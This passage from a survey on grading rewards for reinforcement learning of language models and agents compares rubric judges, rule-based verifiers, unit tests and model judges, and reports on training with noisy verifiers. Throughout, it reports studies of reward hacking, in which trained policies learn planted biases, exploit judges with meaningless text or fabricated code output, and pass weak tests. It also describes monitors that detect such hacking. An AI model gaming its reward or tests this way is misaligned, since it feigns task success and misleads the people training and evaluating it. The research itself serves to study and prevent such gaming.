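In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, represent the problem with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In this model, reward hacking means that training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. To make this visible, the researchers deliberately added a bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The policy trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately.

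This bonus raises the score of an answer with the feature from 0.4 to 0.9, above a better answer that scores 0.7 without the feature. GRPO then reinforces the worse answer and the feature that triggered the bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of instruction-following tasks. On each, they tested biases toward four features: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and the model's praise for its own answer. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to when the total score had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

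These behaviours started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Favoured words appeared by about step 100 on both datasets, while self-praise took more than 450 steps. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, so learning to answer well initially worked against it. The favoured words were about equally common in good and poor answers. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in timing, but six runs are too few to establish it firmly.

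The damage also varied with the planted bias. Training on medical questions without a bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With the bonuses for words or blessings, it rose slightly, but less than it did without a bias. A policy can therefore hack its reward and improve at the same time, which makes the problem easy to miss.

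The researchers then built an agent to find when hacking began, using the training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy might be using, and counts how often the shortcut appears. It then narrows the search to the steps where the shortcut became common.

The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout bias, which it dated 82 steps late. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking but usually dated it less accurately. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a stylistic change is hard to see without comparing earlier answers.

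This test is easier than ordinary training would be. Each run had one strong planted bias, and all six contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The supposedly clean score also came from a language model with its own biases.

### Rubrics written by models

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are expensive to produce, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of theirs. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, they compared human and model-written rubrics as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

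| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics matched the human ones only when the model had a reference answer while writing them. Rubrics written without one did about as well as giving the judge the reference answer directly. Much of the expertise in the best synthetic rubrics therefore came from the reference answers.

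These gains may overstate how much the answers improved. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the trained models in the paper's main experiments. In later studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang, Guo and colleagues, policies learned to exploit the same judge's mistakes.

Model-written rubrics can also contain bad reasoning. Qin, Xie and colleagues (*ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, which the evidence did not give. Under a Claude Sonnet model's rubric, "0.0%" earned full marks on one criterion, on the reasoning that the absence of trials proved the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence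 was insufficient scored 36.

Attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of the eleven models wrote them, and stronger models generally wrote safer ones. But the rates also depend heavily on the model that judges whether an answer is dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only the judging model raised the rate for one author's rubrics from 33.3% to 75.6%.

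In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such faults before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, deals with criteria that are missing or too vague. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor starts with a rubric that a model writes from the question alone. An attacking model then tries to write a poor answer that satisfies every criterion. If the answer gets full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision.

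In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the original rubrics scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets. The revised rubrics did so in 77.1% of cases, and the best competing method in 74.0%. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

Writing out the bad answers was essential. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses, the figure was 71.7%, and the revised rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine test sets. A described weakness may not be real, and a criterion added to prevent it can penalise good answers.

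Training with the better rubrics also produced better policies. The researchers used rubrics for 2,000 chatbot requests to train three small Qwen models, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest model's win rate on one benchmark, adjusted for answer length, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%. The best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%, so most of that gain did not depend on the attacks. The newest model's win rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%.

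Models perform every step in this process, from writing the first rubric to approving the last revision. People supply the instructions for each step and the rules for accepting a change. If the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, that mistake can become a written criterion that the policy is then trained on.

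## Which kind of grader trains the better agent?

The most direct way to compare graders is to train the same model on the same tasks and change only the reward. Few studies have done this with agents. Many more compare a grader's verdicts with expert labels, which takes less compute, but the grader that best matches the labels doesn't always train the best agent.

### Mathematics: rules with a model as backup

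DeepSeek trained the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, mainly with rules that checked the final answer and its format. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models on reasoning problems because a policy may learn to hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the process. It used reward models for general requests, which rules can't check.

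*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the drawbacks of both kinds of grader. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and used GPT-4o's judgments as labels. On a sample of 200 answers, these labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

The rules rarely accepted wrong answers, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct ones. That share fell as the model writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which are harder to match. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes.

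Huang and colleagues therefore added a small language model as a backup. The rules grade every answer first, and the model then rechecks only the answers they reject, to recover any that are correct. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using the rules alone or with one of three backup judges. The table shows each run's best average score on six benchmarks, graded first by rules and then by GPT-4o.

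| Verifier used in training | Score, graded by rules | Score, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Rules alone | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf reasoning model | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Rules, then general-verifier, a judge trained by another group | 57.8 | 60.0 |

The off-the-shelf backup added 3.2 points by the first measure and 2.0 by the second. Much of the gain came from two small sets of competition problems. On one of them, AMC 2023, the model solved three more of the 40 problems. When GPT-4o graded the answers, those two sets accounted for the whole gain, and scores on the other four fell slightly overall. The backup probably helped, but by less than the headline figure.

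#### A better judge that failed in training

The table reports each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse of the run trained with the fine-tuned judge. On answers that the rules reject, fine-tuning had raised the off-the-shelf judge's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and its accuracy on the benchmarks fell. The original judge showed no sign of being hacked.

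Huang and colleagues then tested ten judges on 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers. Two versions of xVerify, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, resisted best, accepting about 1% or less of the answers of the main kinds. Judges that reason in writing generally did worse, and one accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that came with an assurance that they were correct.

This test did not isolate the effect of written reasoning, because xVerify had also been trained on about 190,000 verification examples. The study also did not train a policy against xVerify. SWE-World reports the opposite result in software, where the agent soon exploited the reward model that did not reason.

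The probes would not have predicted the collapse either, since the fine-tuned judge accepted meaningless text in 10.6% of them and the original judge in 20.8%. A later section discusses why a policy finds one loophole and not another. The experiments also used small, dated models, with 1.5-billion-parameter judges in the training runs, and only problems with short answers.

### Software: choosing the best attempt is not enough

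Coding agents usually train on test results, and *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. Shum and colleagues wanted a reward model that could also distinguish between attempts with the same test result. They planned to guide its development by a common measure, how often the reward model picks a successful attempt out of several.

That measure predicted training results poorly. Two early versions, verifier A and verifier B, were almost equally good at picking, raising the share of issues solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points respectively. But when they were used as training rewards, the policy trained with verifier A improved smoothly, while the one trained with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

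An invented example shows how this can happen. Two judges score the same four attempts at the login bug, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

| Attempt | Correct? | Judge 1 score | Judge 1 advantage | Judge 2 score | Judge 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.9 | +1.15 | 0.9 | +1.15 |
| Second | Yes | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.2 | −1.15 |
| Third | No | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.8 | +0.82 |
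| Fourth | No | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.3 | −0.82 |

Both judges give the highest score to a correct attempt, so both look perfect if we only want to pick one attempt. But training uses all four scores. Training on Judge 2's scores reinforces a wrong attempt and pushes the policy away from a correct one as strongly as possible.

#### Ranking accuracy and calibration

AUC captures this difference because it compares every correct attempt with every wrong one. Judge 1 orders all four such pairs in the example correctly, so its AUC is 1. Judge 2 orders two of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than random scores. For the real verifiers, A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

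Shum and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the scores match actual success rates. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, they sort the attempts into ten bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its success rate:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct in bin m − average score in bin m|

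Here n_m is the number of attempts in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose 60 attempts have an average score of 0.9 and 70% of them are correct, while another 40 average 0.2 and 30% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.16. Verifier A's error was about a third of verifier B's.

Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration biases the updates, but their derivation uses a simple training rule that multiplies each update by the raw score. They trained with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Both methods subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, so scoring every attempt 0.2 too high worsens the expected calibration error (ECE) but not the advantages. Calibration errors do damage when they differ between attempts in the same group.

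The experiment can't show whether poor ranking or poor calibration caused the collapse, because verifier B was worse at both. The two verifiers also learned from different data. Verifier A's training examples came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure. Verifier B's examples came from one task collection and from agents other than the one being trained, with four failures for every success.

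Verifiers also did worse with less training data. One trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse attempts when there were more to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt that the verifier wrongly scores very high and therefore picks.

### Combining tests with a learned score

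The final SWE-RM model has 30 billion parameters and can read records of up to 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could have scored only 12.5% of the attempts. Using it to choose among 32 attempts by a Qwen coding model raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 67.0% to 74.6%.

For training, Shum and colleagues added its score, *s*, to a reward based on the tests:

reward = 1 + s if the tests pass

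reward = s if the tests fail

reward = s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish

Here s lies between 0 and 1. As with the rule in *SWE-TRACE*, a failed patch can never earn more than a passing one, but attempts with the same test result can earn different rewards. Two passing patches with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earn 1.9 and 1.4. But the rule does not correct the tests' mistakes, so a broken patch that passes still earns at least 1.

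The same starting model, trained with four different rewards, gave these results on four benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

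On SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, the combination scored 54.8% and tests alone scored 51.8%, a difference of 15 issues out of 500 with one attempt at each. Sampling error on each score is about 2.2 points, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But the combination also beat tests alone on all four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on those benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it improved the policy faster at first but did worse than the combination by the end, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. The poorly calibrated model, trained on only 5,000 examples, shows how much worse a learned reward can be than the tests it replaces.

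SWE-RM, Dockerless and the reward model in SWE-World all depend on tests that someone ran beforehand, so this is not a contest between tests and learning. SWE-RM's labels came from running tests on several agents' attempts, about 100,000 of which were usable. Shum and colleagues tried to keep the tests' errors out of the labels by dropping tasks that no agent had solved.

The two successful combinations use the model differently because the hand-written graders have different weaknesses. In mathematics, the rules reject too many correct answers, so the model is used to accept some of them. In software, test results are too coarse, so the model ranks attempts with the same result. Posterior-GRPO, a method described in the survey by Masud and colleagues, uses a third arrangement, a gate like those used for step rewards. It rewards good reasoning only if the code passes its tests.

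### Web and desktop agents: agreement with experts

Agents that use a browser or a desktop produce long records full of screenshots, and success may depend on a detail that no screenshot shows. Hand-written graders for these tasks are scripts that inspect the final state or match the agent's answer. Most studies compare these scripts with model judges by checking both against expert labels.

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents on tasks from five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The most precise model judge, based on GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1% but a precision of 69.8%, so three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. Judges often treated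 the agent's own account as true. One accepted an attempt to buy cereal in which the agent had only put the box in the cart.

Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen agent on 33.3%, but the scripts and the GPT-4o judge both gave the Qwen agent the higher success rate.

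Model judges have improved since then. SeekJudge, a 9-billion-parameter judge from July 2026, reached 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall on the same benchmark. It reads a written timeline of the attempt and looks up single screenshots as needed, because judges tend to miss the decisive detail when they receive many images at once.

Judges can also be much stricter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task before it sees the attempt, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and separately checks for unwanted side effects, such as buying a warranty the user didn't ask for. On 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures. An older judge, WebJudge, accepted 40%, or 26% when it used the same underlying model as the Universal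 Verifier, GPT-5.2.

On a second set of 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of the failures, but Rosset had used that set to develop it, so 8% is the fairer figure. This strictness also led it to reject about 31% of the successes. It still agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. An expert spent three weeks designing it and wrote about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

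Expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successes and judged eight to be failures. If the same were true across the benchmark, the scripts would be missing fewer real successes than their recall of 55.9% suggests. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure. The reasoning may have helped them notice real mistakes or persuaded them to change correct verdicts.

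#### When scripts can read the program's state

Scripts do much better when they can inspect the application directly. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built checkers for 33 desktop programs and compared their verdicts with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The checkers agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a model judge that could look up screenshots agreed on 95. The judge missed errors that are tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, a difference that a script can detect by reading the file.

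The choice of tasks favoured the scripts, because Wei and colleagues left out tasks that a script could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. Models wrote the scripts, and the first versions agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. A model evaluator then graded 450 practice attempts, and the system investigated where its grades differed from the scripts'. It attributed 76 of the 159 disagreements to faulty scripts and repaired 68 of those. A model judge can therefore help find a script's mistakes even where the finished script is the more accurate grader.

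Other generated checkers have been less reliable. In *SCALECUA* (2026), expert reviewers agreed with model-written scripts on 82.5% of 160 attempts. Knowing that a grader is a script is therefore not enough to judge its accuracy. A script that reads the right part of the program's state is hard to improve on, but one that compares strings can reject half of the successful attempts.

Agreement with experts is a sound basis for choosing a judge to measure agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 attempts by phone agents. Judges that agreed more with the labels also gave more accurate success rates and rankings of agents. But these measures are averages over many finished attempts, and the collapse with verifier B shows that a judge can do well at one use and fail as a training reward.

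### Training a computer-use agent on each kind of reward

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, say theirs is the first study to replace a computer-use benchmark's scripted reward with a model's and compare the results. They trained two small agents with GRPO on tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. Each agent trained separately on tasks in a browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The benchmark's scripts measured success on held-out tasks:

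| Reward in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

Averaged over both agents, training with SeekJudge beat training with the scripts by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. Nearly all of the evidence for that lead comes from the first agent. On the second, Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead was 1.5 points, within the noise, and the other two model judges trailed the scripts by about 5 points. A model reward can match or beat a scripted one here, but replacing the scripts with an arbitrary model judge could easily make the agent worse.

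The result is surprising because the scripts also did the final grading, which should have favoured the agents trained on them. Those agents did do better in training, where the success rate with Qwen3-VL-8B was 56.2% with the scripted reward and 48.9% with SeekJudge. Their advantage disappeared on new tasks, which suggests that they had learned habits specific to the training tasks. Each type of work had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so a larger set might have changed the outcome.

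SeekJudge's reward is also more detailed than a script's, since it combines a graded score for the attempt with the average score of its steps. To test how much this detail matters, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on presentation tasks with a pass-or-fail version of the judge. The agent succeeded on 35.9% of new tasks, compared with 30.4% when trained with scripts and 38.8% with the full reward. The extra detail therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, although these gaps are only rough because results vary between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

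In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a judge that decides what to check in the live program and when there is enough evidence for a verdict. A second model carries out the checks. If every slide needs notes, for example, one slide without them is enough to fail the task. The judge is rewarded when its verdict matches that of the benchmark's script, with a bonus for reaching a correct verdict without extra checks.

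The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the scripts on 82.0% of OSWorld attempts, and GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same job, agreed on 81.9%. The trained judge did better than GPT-5.4 on mobile tasks it had not trained on (77.5% against 64.0%), but it reached only 62.8% on a web benchmark. Using it as a reward raised an agent's rate of success within four tries by 3.21 percentage points, or nine of 280 tasks. That experiment compared the judge only with other model-based rewards, so it doesn't show whether the judge trains a better agent than the scripts it learned from.

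### What developers use

In published work, the choice of grader mostly depends on what a program can check in each task. Masud and colleagues recommend grading code completion by comparing the output with a reference instead of running tests, since the output is often a fragment that can't run. In the more than 50 papers they surveyed, learned scores mainly supplement these checks or cover qualities such as readability.

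The Qwen Team similarly uses tests to grade software fixes and its interactive judge to grade web pages. DeepSeek also varied its grader by task, avoiding neural reward models for R1's checkable answers but using a learned verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs.

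## How much verifier error can training tolerate?

Every kind of grader makes mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much those mistakes harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed a coding model's test results 15% of the time, and the trained model scored about half a point lower. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a math model on wrong answer keys, and it scored 9 points lower than a model trained on correct ones.

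These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Plesner and his co-authors sampled new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same error every time. The amount of error also differed, since Zhu and Kang's 9-point loss came from a set in which every key was wrong.

### Random and persistent errors

Suppose a verifier reverses 15% of its verdicts at random, with a new draw for each attempt. Correct patches for the login bug then pass 85% of the time, and wrong ones pass 15% of the time. A wrong patch that passes once will probably fail the next time the policy writes it. The average reward is 0.70 higher for correct patches than for wrong ones, compared with 1 higher under a perfect verifier, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct patches.

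Now suppose the verifier's only mistake is that it always accepts the patch that admits a password made of spaces. Of 100 attempts, 40 are right, and 9 of the 60 wrong ones are this patch. The false positive rate is again 15%, and the verifier never rejects a right attempt, so its error rates are the better of the two. But the broken patch earns a reward of 1 every time, the same as a right one. If training makes both kinds of accepted patch more common in the same proportion until nothing else is left, 40 out of 49 attempts (82%) will be right and the rest will be the broken patch. Every attempt then passes, so learning stops, and the false positive rate has risen from 15% to 100%.

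Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the random case mathematically. They describe a verifier by a single number:

J = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

If 15% of verdicts are flipped at random, the verifier accepts 85% of right attempts and 15% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.70. Under GRPO, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the attempts are right, the gap is 0.70 / 0.5, or 1.4, instead of the 2 it would be without verifier errors. According to the analysis, wrong attempts eventually disappear whenever J is above zero, and noise only changes how long this takes. The policy learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python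 tasks, the switch from improvement to decline came at zero, as predicted.

J can be misleading when errors are persistent. The verifier that always accepts the one broken patch starts with a J of 0.85, higher than the random verifier's 0.70, but its J falls to 0 by the end of the example.

Random errors can also lower final scores, because real training runs stop before wrong attempts disappear. Gupta and Joshi report that when J was 0.3, runs by Rad and colleagues ended with scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The lower score came from the run with more false positives. In another study they review, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, and with such a penalty, longer training may never bring scores up to those reached with clean rewards.

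### How much random noise is too much?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using the true test results. The scores below are roughly the percentage of tests passed, averaged over two late checkpoints. The model scored 48.7 before training.

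| Chance of reversing a group's results | Score | Change from clean training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 15% | 88.5 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The loss at 15% noise is small, but the interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. The experiment also used an unusually mild kind of noise. Reversing a whole group's results flips the sign of each advantage, so at 15% noise the policy gets the correct update 85% of the time and its exact opposite 15% of the time, which makes the average update 70% of the correct one.

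Flipping attempts separately also scrambles their ranking within the group. At a 10% flip rate, flipping whole groups lowered the model's best score by 0.9 points, flipping attempts separately by 3.6, and flipping single tests by 4.6. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 after training with 40% of questions flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped.

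### Answer keys that are wrong every time

Some earlier evidence that training tolerates verifier error came from mislabelled data. According to Zhu and Kang, a 2025 study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers labelled wrong and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

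Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With every answer key wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller amounts of error did much less damage. The model lost about 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong, and a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half of them wrong.

Wrong answer keys for half of the problems therefore did far less harm than reversing half of the test results did in the coding experiment. The tasks and models differed, but a plausible reason is that the policy still learns correctly from the problems whose keys are right. When a verifier reverses half of its verdicts at random, the policy can't learn from any problem which attempts are right. A persistent error can thus be less harmful than a random one when it affects only its own problem.

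Mistakes in real datasets can still be common enough to hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave results 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. In their mathematics experiments, methods designed to correct for random noise did not recover the loss from wrong answer keys.

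Results for Qwen models on mathematics need extra caution. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before. It could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each. When training seems to tolerate bad rewards, some of the gain may come from what the model already knew.

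### One habit that works on every task

A verifier's mistake does more damage when the policy can trigger it on any problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on the task and on what the model writes, and random if it depends only on whether the attempt is right. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can always compute the true answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. The table shows how often the trained models solved a new problem in one attempt.

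| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

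The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. They stopped improving once nearly every attempt passed. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that interfered with getting the right answer. A later section explains how policies find such loopholes.

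A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the trained model. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it ended up worse, possibly because it taught them to answer too high or too low.

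The consistency of the verifier's errors mattered more. When the "python" rule accepted wrong answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier.

Systematic rejections were much less harmful, because a policy can often learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. This only works if some correct answers can pass, so the policy learns nothing about a subject if the verifier rejects every answer in it.

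### Real tests with real gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the gaps in tests that people actually use. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and the standard for judging them before seeing the results. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task) or the stricter MBPP+ tests (about 105 per task). Zhang did five 400-step runs with each reward, then graded all the resulting models on 292 new tasks with the stricter kind of test.

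The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward in training, but models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. The 90% interval for that difference ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance.

The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps either. Of the attempts that earned reward from the original tests, 14.5% failed the stricter tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. This share showed no growth in two other small models over 800 steps, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected. Zhang reviewed all the rewarded attempts that failed the stricter tests in the first model's runs and found that about half were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the stricter tests.

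These errors were as persistent as the ones Egashira and colleagues planted, since a wrong program that passes a weak test passes it every time. But a gap in one task's tests doesn't teach the policy a habit it can reuse on other tasks, and wrong programs that pass earn no more reward than correct ones. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that the weak tests mostly failed to correct existing mistakes.

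Zhang limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and short training runs. Even under those conditions, the average may hide some harm. On new tasks whose original tests had gaps, the Qwen models trained with the weak tests did 1.6 points worse, but one of the other models showed the opposite pattern.

### Judges with the same accuracy can train different policies

A model judge's errors depend on the response, so random flips simulate them poorly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had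 lower precision. Each result comes from a single run.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked in a second study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, whether rubric rewards need an expensive judge. They trained Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 judges. Three frontier models graded the trained policies and also provided the labels for measuring each judge's accuracy.

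Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was one of the best judges to train with. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models. Across all the subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored an average of 1 point below the best available result. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results, so a developer picking a judge in advance might do worse. Policies trained with the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate scored an average of 2.7 points below the best result, and on the full set of medical questions they achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

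An inexpensive judge is not necessarily inaccurate, and the study does not show that any inaccurate judge is good enough for training. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same F1 score (about 0.76), a measure that combines precision and recall. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but when Qwen3 8B graded a policy that started as a copy of itself, that policy ended up worse than before training. Shared blind spots might explain this, but the study did not test for them. It also did not test for reward hacking, and the language models that did the final grading may have missed the same errors as the training judges.

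Measuring accuracy still helps to rule out the worst judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with accuracy of 81% or lower made the policy worse, and judges with accuracy of 92% or higher improved it.

### Typical errors of each kind of grader

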